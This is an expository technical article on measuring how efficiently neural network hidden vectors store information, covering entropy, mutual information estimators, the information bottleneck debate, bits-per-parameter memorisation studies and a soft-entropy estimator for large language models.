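# Measuring how efficiently neural networks store information in their hidden vectors, from small to very large models

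## What it means to store information efficiently in a hidden vector

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is called a hidden vector, or representation, and the number of entries in it is its width, or dimension. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay fixed, while the hidden vectors change with each input.

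A network's hidden vectors carry the information about an input that the network needs to produce a correct output. Efficiency, loosely, is how much of that information a vector holds for its size. Researchers have tried to measure this efficiency in networks with a few dozen units and in language models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Those language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one hidden vector per token at every layer. Attention moves information between tokens by adding to each token's vector a weighted blend of other tokens' vectors. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are used to process any one token.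 It also lists 93 layers and a width of 7,168, which makes about 667,000 hidden numbers per token. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the successor, K3.1 Pro, also has 93 layers but changes the attention mechanism in 24 of them.

### Bits, codes and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

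$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certainty has none.

The logarithm comes from the length of messages. Suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and someone encodes them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The codeword lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which equal $-\log_2 p$ for each letter, and the average length is 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy. No code that the receiver can decode without ambiguity has a shorter average length. The codeword 0 uses up every bit string that begins with 0, which is half of all possible strings and matches A's probability of 1/2.

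Real probabilities are rarely neat powers of two. Arithmetic coding, a method that encodes a whole message at once, gets around this with an overhead of a bit or two per message. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, spell out the consequence for language models: the loss that training minimises, the cross-entropy, is the expected length of the training text when the model's probabilities drive the code. (Software usually computes it with natural logarithms, in units called nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

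Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, each six tokens long, with a vocabulary of 60. Without knowledge of the grammar, encoding a string takes 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits. The grammar allows only two million strings, all equally likely, so with perfect knowledge of it, encoding a string takes 20.93 bits. Knowing the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits per string.

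Conditional entropy, $H(X \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who already has $Y$. Mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero when the two variables are independent. It also differs from accuracy. If $Y$ is a copy of a fair coin flip $X$ and the copy is wrong 1% of the time, $Y$ carries 0.919 bits about $X$ rather than 0.99, because the receiver can't tell which copies are wrong.

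*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a hidden vector $Z$ as its mutual information with the input, and the vector's expressivity as its mutual information with the output to be predicted.

The data processing inequality says that if $Z$ depends only on the input, and a later vector $W$ depends only on $Z$, then $W$ cannot carry more information than $Z$ about anything in the input or about the correct output. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied this to the layers of a network to show that no later layer can recover information about the output that an earlier layer has lost. (The information bottleneck is the idea that a good layer keeps what predicts the output and drops the rest.) The raw input therefore holds at least as much information about the correct output as any hidden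 vector does. If a deep layer is more useful than the raw pixels, it is because the layer holds less irrelevant information or holds the answer in a form that is easier to use.

The theorem needs a strict chain, and transformers only partly supply one. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so one token's vector at layer 20 may well carry more about the answer than the same token's vector at layer 10. The inequality holds for all the tokens' vectors at a layer taken together. Kimi K3 loosens even that. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* describes how *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026)

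 leaves one feature of this model outside its theory: layers that take input directly from the residual streams of earlier layers, the running vectors to which each layer adds its output. Information missing at one layer can then, in principle, come back at the next.

### A vector with four states

A network that sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs might have a hidden vector of two numbers, each either +1 or −1. The first number is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the second is +1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. If all four combinations are equally likely, the vector holds 2 bits. The task depends on only one of them, so the vector's efficiency is one half.

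The other bit is wasted for this task, but efficiency depends on the task as well as the vector. If the task were to sort photographs by both animal and setting, the same vector would have an efficiency of 1.

Efficiency also depends on what counts as size. A computer that stores each number in 16 bits uses 32 bits for the two-number vector, which therefore holds 1 bit of task-relevant information per 32 bits of storage. Adding six numbers that are always zero lowers the ratio to 1 in 128, although half of the information in the vector still serves the task.

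Doubling the first number and adding the second puts the four states on a line, at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The vector still holds 2 bits and the task still needs one, but the states now occupy one direction instead of two, so the task information per direction has doubled. A cut-off at zero still separates cats from dogs, but no single cut-off now separates the indoor photographs, at −1 and 3, from the outdoor ones, at −3 and 1. Mutual information is the same in both layouts, so it does not reflect this difference.

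### What to divide by what

Every measure of efficiency is a ratio, or becomes one when someone compares two networks, and measures differ in both the numerator and the denominator. The table lists the main kinds and their values for the two-number pet vector at 16 bits per number.

| Kind of measure | Numerator | Denominator | Pet vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality ratio | Information about the output | Information about the input | 1/2 |
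| Normalised entropy | Entropy of the vector | The most entropy it could have over its four states | 2/2 |
| Probes and codelength (how well a small trained model predicts labels from the vector) | Bits saved on the labels | Entropy of the labels | 1/1 |
| Soft rank and hard rank | Directions in use | Width | 2/2 |
| Feature counts | Distinct features | Width | 2/2 |
| Text reconstruction | Bits of text recovered with the vector's help | Width times precision | 2/32, if the four states stand for four texts |
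| Shrinking tests | Task performance that survives | Numbers or bits left | Full accuracy with 1 number of 2 |

All of these readings are correct, and they range from 1/16 to 1. Conklin and colleagues use two of them, which can move in opposite directions. They divide a vector's entropy by its maximum and call the result efficiency, which measures how full the vector is. They also divide expressivity by complexity and call the result optimality, which measures how free the vector is of unneeded information. Either property could fairly be called efficiency. Deleting the indoor/outdoor bit from the pet vector raises its optimality from one half to 1 but lowers its entropy from the original maximum to half of that.

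Tishby and Zaslavsky use another ratio, dividing the information that the network's prediction carries about the correct output by the information that the input carries about that output. This ratio measures completeness, so applying it to a layer would give the raw photograph a perfect score despite its irrelevant pixels.

Width times precision is easy to compute from a model card, but using it as the denominator makes efficiency hard to compare across model sizes. One Kimi K3 vector at 16 bits per number takes up 114,688 bits, and a next token from a vocabulary of 160,000 has an entropy of at most 17.3 bits, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1 in 6,600. The smallest transformers trained in *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) have a width of 32 and a vocabulary of 2,048, so at the same precision the limit is 11 bits out of 512, or about 1 in 47.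 The limit is about 140 times lower for the large model because width grew much faster than the logarithm of the vocabulary, not because the model packs its vectors less well. The next token's entropy is also too small a numerator, because later tokens use the same vector through attention.

Some ratios don't involve hidden vectors at all. Yuan and colleagues score a whole model by how much it compresses text, divided by the logarithm of the computation it needs. Without adjustment, this score fell almost linearly as computation increased within a family of models. They then added a constant to the numerator, chosen so that models of different sizes within a family score nearly the same. The resulting score is useful for comparing families, but it is steady across sizes partly because the constant was chosen to make it so.

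Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal numbers, want such ratios for several reasons. A total in bits tells them how much there is to explain. If a list of named features accounts for 1 bit of a vector that holds 2, half of the vector remains unexplained. The number of features per dimension affects where they look for features, because reading a vector one number at a time cannot work when it holds more features than dimensions (superposition). Conklin and colleagues argue that large networks are hard to understand from their parts alone, so they want a quantity that describes a whole model of any size and relates to how well it performs. That requires a ratio that keeps its meaning as networks grow.

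### Facts in the weights

A model stores the facts it has learned in its weights, so how many it has learned is a separate question from how efficiently its hidden vectors store information. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) distinguishes the weights, which represent the training set, from the hidden vectors, which represent new inputs. For example, the vectors for "the capital of France is" exist only while a model processes that phrase, but the link to Paris is already in the weights.

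Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Morris and colleagues trained models on random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The second estimate uses code lengths directly. A random sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 has an entropy of 64 × 11, or 704 bits. The amount the model has memorised is this entropy minus the sequence's code length under the trained model, summed over the whole dataset. This total rises with the size of the dataset, then levels off at the model's capacity.

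Ordinary text makes it harder to measure how much a model has memorised, because learning a rule shortens the code just as memorising a string does. Morris and colleagues argue that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalise. Wang and colleagues dispute this. In their small transformers, the code lengths of training strings and unseen strings fell together from early in training, towards the 14.51 bits that knowing the grammar alone can save.

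The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter vary with the experimental setup. Allen-Zhu and Li got only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of transformers, and found 0.78. Numerical precision had a small effect in the experiments of Morris and colleagues, where going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Because each parameter took up twice as many bits, the share of that storage holding information fell from 22% to 12%.

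The most recent check shows how much the result depends on which parameters are counted. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. Their largest set had 49,920 facts, each with one of 16,640 possible answers, or about 700,000 bits in total. The attention and feed-forward layers of the smallest successful model had 4,617 parameters. That gives about 150 bits per parameter, several times what a 32-bit number can hold, because the count leaves out the embedding table. This table stores one learned vector for every entity and relation and contains 99% of the model's parameters. With the table included, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

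Basareh and colleagues also found that the required vector width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts. Vectors of 19 numbers were enough for the largest dataset. With datasets of up to 6,240 facts, a power law also fitted acceptably, and only the larger datasets ruled it out. Someone who tested only the smaller datasets could therefore have extrapolated from the wrong curve.

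## Estimating mutual information in small networks

Researchers calculate the bits-per-parameter figures from code lengths, which they get from a language model's own probabilities. A network doesn't assign probabilities to its hidden vectors, so researchers have to estimate those probabilities to calculate the mutual information between a hidden vector and the input. They first tried this on networks with a few dozen units, and even for networks this small they disagreed for years about what the estimates meant.

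### The information bottleneck

Those early measurements were tests of a theory. The information bottleneck turns "keep what predicts the output and drop the rest" into a quantity to minimise:

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Z$ the hidden vector and $Y$ the correct output, so the formula is complexity minus $\beta$ times expressivity. $\beta$ sets how many bits of complexity one bit of expressivity is worth. The pet vector, with its animal bit and its indoor/outdoor bit, scores $2-\beta$ on the task of telling cats from dogs. Dropping the indoor/outdoor bit lowers the score to $1-\beta$, and dropping both bits gives 0. The vector with the lowest score therefore keeps only the animal bit if $\beta$ is above 1, and nothing if $\beta$ is below 1.

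The information plane plots complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point, and the slope of the line from the origin to that point is the layer's optimality ratio. The data processing inequality prevents expressivity from exceeding complexity, so no point lies above the diagonal. Depending on the data, the best curve that any encoding can reach may lie below it. The points move across the plane as the network trains.

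### Binning a network of 43 units

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) plotted these paths for a network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each input was a pattern of 12 binary values representing 12 points on a sphere. All 4,096 patterns were equally likely, so the input had an entropy of 12 bits. The label was binary and slightly noisy, and the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about it. The labelling rule ignored rotations of the sphere, so the patterns fell into 64 groups. A layer could therefore keep only the group, which takes at most 6 bits, without losing any information about the label.

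Their estimator works on one layer at a time:

1. Run all 4,096 patterns through the network and record the layer's vector for each.
2. Cut the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replace every number in the vector with the index of its bin. A vector of three numbers becomes something like (4, 27, 30).
3. Count how many patterns share each index list, and divide by 4,096 to get the list's probability.
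4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities. A given pattern always produces the same list, so $H(Z \mid X)$ is zero and the entropy is the complexity.
5. For each list, average the label probabilities of the patterns that share it. The resulting drop in uncertainty about the label is the expressivity.

The complexity is 12 bits if every pattern has its own list, and 1 bit if half the patterns share one list and the other half share another. The two-unit layer has only 30 × 30 = 900 possible lists, so its estimate cannot exceed 9.8 bits.

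Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of the network from different random weights, each on a random 85% of the patterns. Expressivity rose for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), and then complexity fell over a much longer phase. The switch happened at about epoch 350, when random variation between weight updates began to outweigh their average direction. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that this randomness causes the compression, and that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. These conclusions fit their own runs on 5% of the patterns less well, because the compression phase in those runs also removed information about the label.

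(Conklin and colleagues describe these as networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The paths in the information plane came from synthetic tasks. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used MNIST only to check the weight updates.)

### The dispute over compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code and reproduced the compression. Then they changed the activation function, the non-linear function each unit applies to its weighted sum. The original network used tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. When they replaced it with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, complexity rose throughout training and the compression phase disappeared.

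We can see why with a single unit. The unit multiplies an input drawn from a standard Gaussian by a weight and applies tanh, and we sort the outputs into 30 bins. With a weight of 1, the outputs spread over all the bins and the entropy is about 4.9 bits, close to the maximum. With a very large weight, nearly every output lands in one of the two outermost bins, so the entropy is about 1 bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. A ReLU unit outputs zero for half its inputs, but its other outputs spread out further as the weight grows, so its entropy keeps rising.

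The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, where Saxe and colleagues replaced the bins with an estimator that treats each vector as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud. They also found that compression looked much the same when every update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had said caused compression. Contrary to the theory, some networks generalised well without compressing. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about that part, which supports the original intuition, but they lost it during the fitting phase, while their total information about the input was still growing.

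Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, replied that fixed bins were poorly suited to this comparison. Using estimators that adapt to the range of a layer's activity, they also found compression in networks with non-saturating activation functions.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) had already raised the more basic problem that the true mutual information in these networks does not change. A deterministic network with tanh units almost never maps two different inputs to exactly the same vector. Each of the 4,096 patterns has its own vector, even in the two-unit layer, so the complexity is 12 bits in every layer at every epoch. For continuous inputs it is infinite. Likewise, the pet vector would still have 2 bits if its four states were squeezed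 to within a millionth of each other. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins small enough, the estimated curves flattened at 12 bits.

The rise and fall that both sides had plotted was wrong as an estimate of mutual information, but the error was systematic. Vectors share bins only when they are close together, so binned entropy measures clustering at a resolution set by the bin size. I think the fall in tanh networks was real clustering, mistaken for a loss of mutual information.

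Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, both during training and afterwards, so that the mutual information could change. Vectors closer together than the size of the noise then become hard to tell apart, and the network itself loses the difference between them. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with the earlier studies, which used noise or bins only in the measurement. An MNIST network made about 50 mistakes on the validation images without noise, 50 with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, 86 with 0.2, and 2,200 with 0.5.

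The noisy version of the tanh network did compress, and scatter plots showed its vectors gathering into clusters as it did so. Constraining the weight matrices to stay close to orthonormal removed the compression, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a two-unit example that compresses with leaky ReLU, a function that never flattens out, so clustering does not require saturation. These experiments strongly undermine the claim that networks generalise because they compress. Some networks do compress, and how much depends on the activation function, the constraints on the weights and the amount of noise.

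Estimating mutual information took many samples even for this small network, whose input has only 4,096 possible values. The worst-case theorem requires 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats, though in practice the estimates stopped changing at 4 million. The number of samples the theorem requires also grows exponentially with the width of the layer.

### Estimators without bins

Nearest-neighbour estimators replace fixed bins with distances between samples. The standard one, KSG, takes $N$ pairs of an input $x$ and a vector $z$. For each pair it finds the distance to the $k$-th closest other pair, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in $x$ alone ($n_x$) and in $z$ alone ($n_z$). The estimate in nats is

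$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_z+1) \big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the samples and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the variables are independent, many samples are close in $x$ but far away in $z$, the counts are large, and the terms roughly cancel. If the variables are tightly linked, the counts are small and the estimate is high. But the counts cannot fall below $k-1$, so the estimate cannot exceed $\psi(N)-\psi(k)$. With 10,000 samples and $k=1$, that is 9.8 nats, or about 14 bits, however much information the vector holds.

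Variational estimators train a second network, the critic, to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The critic assigns a score $f(x,z)$ to each pair. MINE, one of the best known, looks for the critic that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x,z)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{f(x,z)}\big].$$

With exact averages, this quantity never exceeds the true mutual information, and the best possible critic reaches it. But the second term is hard to estimate because an average of exponentials can depend almost entirely on rare pairs with huge scores, which a finite sample will usually miss.

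InfoNCE avoids that instability by working within a batch of $K$ pairs. For each $x_i$, the critic has to pick out the matching $z_i$ from all $K$ vectors:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{e^{f(x_i,z_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x_i,z_j)}}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes the matching pair, so the fraction cannot exceed the batch size $K$ and the estimate cannot exceed $\ln K$. For a batch of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats (7 bits), and each additional bit requires doubling the batch. A batch of 10,000 raises the limit to 13.3 bits but requires the critic to score 100 million pairs.

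McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, tested these estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, whose true mutual information has a simple formula. They used 128 samples per training step and tuned each estimator's settings to bring its estimate as close as possible to the true value, so the figures (in nats) are a best case.

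| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stops at its ceiling. MINE goes higher but was highly unstable, and still misses two thirds of the largest value. The last column is McAllester and Stratos's own proposal, which trains one model to predict $X$ alone and another to predict $X$ from $Y$, then subtracts the second cross-entropy from the first. (The version in the table assumed Gaussian data, which was correct here. A version with the wrong assumption did about as well.)

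### What 10,000 samples can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos also proved that a better critic cannot solve the problem for lower bounds that hold with high confidence whatever the data distribution.

Suppose we know the distribution $p$ of real pairs exactly but can only sample from the distribution $q$ of mismatched pairs. The mutual information is the divergence of $p$ from $q$, which is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over real pairs. If we replace $q$ with a mixture that draws from $p$ with probability $1/N$ and from $q$ otherwise, every pair has at least $1/N$ of its probability under $p$, so the divergence is at most $\ln N$. But $N$ samples from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of including no draw from $p$, in which case they are distributed exactly like samples from $q$. A method that often reported a divergence above $\ln N$ on samples from $q$ would therefore also do so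 too often on samples from the mixture, where the divergence is never that large.

For 10,000 samples, $\ln N$ is 9.21 nats, or 13.3 bits. This limit assumes that $p is known exactly, which is odd. McAllester and Stratos prove a looser limit for someone who has only $N$ real pairs. It is $2\ln N + 5$ nats, or 33.8 bits for 10,000 pairs, so guaranteeing 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion pairs. In the original analysis of MINE, the scaling appeared far better, but McAllester and Stratos traced this to an error in the proof.

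An estimator can avoid the theorem's limit either by assuming something about the distribution, as Goldfeld and colleagues did when they added noise of a known shape, or by giving up the guarantee. The difference of entropies gives up the guarantee, since each cross-entropy overestimates its entropy and the errors may not cancel. On real text, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, whose mutual information should be zero, it gave about −2.5 bits, so the error was small at least at the low end of the scale.

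### Recent benchmarks

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information, mostly between 0 and 10 nats. No estimator was best overall. For pairs of single numbers, InfoNCE with a mid-sized critic had an average error of 3.07 with 100 samples, 1.20 with 1,000 and 1.07 with 10,000. MINE's errors at the same sample sizes were 1.92, 1.41 and 1.36. The last tenfold increase in data barely reduced the error, and a larger critic didn't help.

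Nearest-neighbour methods outperformed the variational ones in low dimensions, especially when mutual information was high, and needed less computation. But one variant's average error rose from 1.48 on correlated Gaussians to 4.94 when one variable was a rounded copy of the other, and on raw images the distance calculations needed too much computation to run. Estimators built on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data, performed best when mutual information was high, but they needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when they had too few.

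High dimension matters less if the data have a simple structure underneath. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested neural estimators on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors built from only 10 underlying variables, using critics that first map each vector to a short summary. But in one of its tests on 10-dimensional data, every estimate was too low even with unlimited samples, although the neural estimates were closer to the true value than those of a linear baseline.

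### Task-Information Cost

A ratio of two such estimates can serve as a measure of efficiency. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, define the Task-Information Cost as

$$\mathrm{CTI} = \frac{I(Z;H)}{I(Z;Y)}.$$

This ratio resembles the inverse of the optimality ratio, so lower is better and 1 is ideal. But $H$ is the last hidden vector of a trained network, and $Z$ is a new noisy layer of 256 numbers that Inoue and colleagues attach to it. They freeze the network and train only the new layer and a linear classifier, with a penalty on the information that $Z$ keeps about $H$. This avoids the problem of infinite information, because the distribution of the noise in $Z$ has a known shape. However, the ratio measures the attached layer, so it describes the original network only indirectly.

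The estimate of $I(Z;H)$ is an upper bound and the estimate of $I(Z;Y)$ is a lower bound, so the value computed from them tends to be too high.

Inoue and colleagues used the ratio, where lower is better, to compare ordinary backpropagation with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units it joins are active together. They trained networks with one or five hidden layers of up to 1,536 units to classify video clips, and pruned about 90% of the connections. On a dataset with 100 classes, the five-layer networks reached 59.1% accuracy with a ratio of 189 under backpropagation, and 56.9% with a ratio of 21 under the Hebbian rule. Over all matched runs, the ratio was 5.4 times as high on average with backpropagation.

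That gap depends heavily on the setup. With one hidden layer, the costs on the same dataset were 25 for backpropagation and 21 for the Hebbian rule. On MNIST the order reversed, with 9.3 for backpropagation and 12.1 for the Hebbian rule, and backpropagation was also more accurate. The penalty matters just as much: raising it a hundredfold cut the Hebbian network's cost from 79 to 9, while accuracy fell from 57.7% to 51.1%. A cost of 21 therefore means little unless the penalty, dataset and accuracy are reported with it. The method did not work with ten hidden layers, where accuracy dropped to between 7% and 10% and Inoue and colleagues did not interpret the cost.

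### Why binning stops at small networks

Large models rule out binning on memory alone, as Conklin and colleagues calculate for OLMo 2 32B, an open language model with 64 layers and a width of 5,120. Their version of the method stores one entry per bin for every hidden number. With 50 bins, a single sequence of 512 tokens needs

$$50 \times 64 \times 5{,}120 \times 512 \approx 8.4 \text{ billion}$$

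entries. Storing only the index of the occupied bin would cut this to 168 million, which is manageable.

A harder problem is that the possible index lists can far outnumber the samples. Goldfeld and colleagues encountered this with an MNIST network whose narrowest hidden layer had 128 units. Even with two bins per unit, there are 2¹²⁸ possible lists for 10,000 images. Almost every image had a unique list, so the estimate stayed near log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, for every layer throughout training. At a width of 5,120 and with 50 bins per unit, there are 50⁵¹²⁰ possible lists. Ten thousand sequences of 512 tokens supply 5.12 million vectors, and if each has a unique list, the estimate is 22.3 bits whether the model is trained or random, because it is only the logarithm of the sample size.

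Grouping the vectors into clusters instead of bins keeps the number of categories small. But for OLMo 2 32B, this would require about 9,600 separate clusterings, one for each of 64 layers at each of about 150 training checkpoints, and a second pass through the data to assign vectors to clusters. Conklin and colleagues instead used a soft-entropy estimator, which compares each vector with 100 fixed random directions and needs only one pass.

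## Entropy estimates for large language models

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, introduced soft entropy to avoid binning. For small transformers, Conklin had binned each hidden number separately and averaged the entropies, which ignores any dependence between the numbers. Soft entropy uses the whole vector and replaces the bins with a fixed set of reference directions. Each vector counts partly towards several directions instead of being assigned to just one.

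### The soft-entropy estimator

Conklin and colleagues apply the estimator to one layer at a time:

1. Divide every hidden vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw $m$ random directions once, at the start. They use $m = 100$.
3. Compute the cosine $c_i$ between the vector and each reference direction. The cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.
4. Turn the 100 cosines into positive weights that add up to 1, with a softmax.
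5. Average the weights over all the vectors.
6. Compute the entropy of the averaged weights.

The softmax in step 4 is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number called the temperature. A very low temperature puts all the weight on the closest direction, which amounts to binning. A very high one gives every direction the same weight.

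If all the vectors point the same way, a few reference directions take most of the average weight and the entropy is low. If the vectors are spread evenly over all directions, each reference direction gets about 1/100 of the weight and the entropy is close to its maximum of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Conklin and colleagues divide by this maximum and average over the layers, so a model's entropy lies between 0 and 1.

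The estimator uses little memory because step 5 keeps only a running total for each of 100 weights per layer, or 6,400 numbers for the 64 layers of OLMo 2 32B. The usual sample was 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large web crawl. Processing them took 10 to 70 minutes on two to eight H100 chips, depending on the size of the model.

### Making different widths comparable

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between a fixed vector of width $d$ and a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for a width of 2,048 and 0.014 for 5,120. At a fixed temperature, the wider model's weights would therefore be more equal, and its vectors would look more evenly spread even if they were not.

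Conklin and colleagues correct for this by setting the temperature to about

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d \ln m}}.$$

With 100 reference directions, $\ln m$ is 4.61, so the temperature is 0.0073 for a width of 2,048 and 0.0046 for a width of 5,120. In both cases, the standard deviation of the cosines divided by the temperature is $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, or about 3.03, so the spread of the scores entering the softmax does not depend on the width.

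The rule comes from matching two ranges. The softmax in effect blurs each vector into a patch on the sphere, and the patch is narrower at lower temperatures. The least uniform set of vectors possible, with all of them pointing the same way, gives a single patch. In high dimensions this patch's divergence from a uniform spread is about $1/(2d\varepsilon^2)$ nats. The largest divergence from uniform that 100 weights can have is $\ln 100$, and setting the two equal gives the rule. (In practice they use slightly more exact bounds, computed once per model.)

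The thesis had no such correction. Conklin used 50 reference directions and multiplied every cosine by 100, equivalent to a temperature of 0.01, at every width. The Pythia models are open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their widths range from 128 to 5,120, so the standard deviation of the scores falls from 8.8 in the narrowest to 1.4 in the widest. Conklin found that entropy per layer rose steadily with model size and expected this, since wider layers should hold more information. But the fixed temperature alone would also raise the estimate as width increases.

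A second comparison in the thesis avoids the problem by always using the estimator at the same width. Conklin cut every vector into blocks of 32 numbers, estimated the entropy of each block and averaged the results. By this measure, entropy fell in the largest Pythia models, and the 12-billion-parameter model's entropy was close to that of the smallest model. Conklin compares this to Morse code, which needs longer messages than the alphabet but only two symbols. A wide vector can likewise spread its information over many blocks and use each less fully.

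The average over blocks doesn't measure how much information a whole vector holds. If two blocks are copies, the vector holds less than if they were independent, but the average is the same. Conklin acknowledges that splitting vectors into blocks breaks some dependencies, but thinks the effect is small, based on tests with artificial distributions.

Larger Pythia models are both wider and deeper, so Conklin also used versions of BERT that differ only in width or only in depth. BERT is an older language model that fills in masked words. Widening its vectors from 128 to 768 numbers had a much stronger effect than going from 2 layers to 12. Widening raised the share of the estimated information that reflects neighbouring tokens and lowered the share that reflects the current token alone.

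The evidence that soft entropy tracks true entropy comes from Gaussian samples with 16 to 256 dimensions. Soft entropy was more accurate than binning, and it was more accurate than clustering when only 100 samples were available, though clustering was slightly more accurate overall in the higher-dimensional cases. This is fairly weak support for using soft entropy on hidden vectors with 5,120 dimensions. Hidden vectors are not Gaussian, as Conklin notes, and comparing the estimate with the exact value required a conversion that can add error. A Gaussian's entropy depends on its scale, which step 1 discards, so any agreement on scale must come from the conversion.

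### Complexity and expressivity from labels

Mutual information needs a second entropy, for the vectors that share a label. To get complexity at the token level, Conklin and colleagues group the vectors by the token they belong to. They average the weights within each group, compute the group's entropy, and subtract the groups' average entropy, weighted by how common each token is, from the entropy of all the vectors:

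$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x p(x)\,H(Z \mid X = x).$$

Suppose a text contains only the words "cat" and "dog", equally often, and the estimator has four reference directions. The vectors for "cat" have average weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and those for "dog" have 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaged over all the vectors, the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.722 bits. Each word's weights have an entropy of 1.357 bits. The complexity is the difference, 0.365 bits, or 0.18 after dividing by the maximum of 2 bits.

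Expressivity applies the same formula to the same vectors, but groups them by the text that follows. At the token level, all the vectors just before "Paris" form one group. The optimality ratio is expressivity divided by complexity, so it compares how tightly vectors cluster by what comes next with how tightly they cluster by the current token.

The input to a language model is all the preceding text, not just the current token. Most long contexts occur only once, so there are no repetitions to average over, and Conklin and colleagues approximate the full context with short runs of tokens. On the input side, a bigram label is the current token and the one before it, and trigram and quadgram labels go back one and two tokens further. On the output side, they use the same number of following tokens. They include tokens beyond the next one because, during training, the predictions of later tokens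 also draw on the current vector through attention. Each vector still belongs to a single token, however long its label is.

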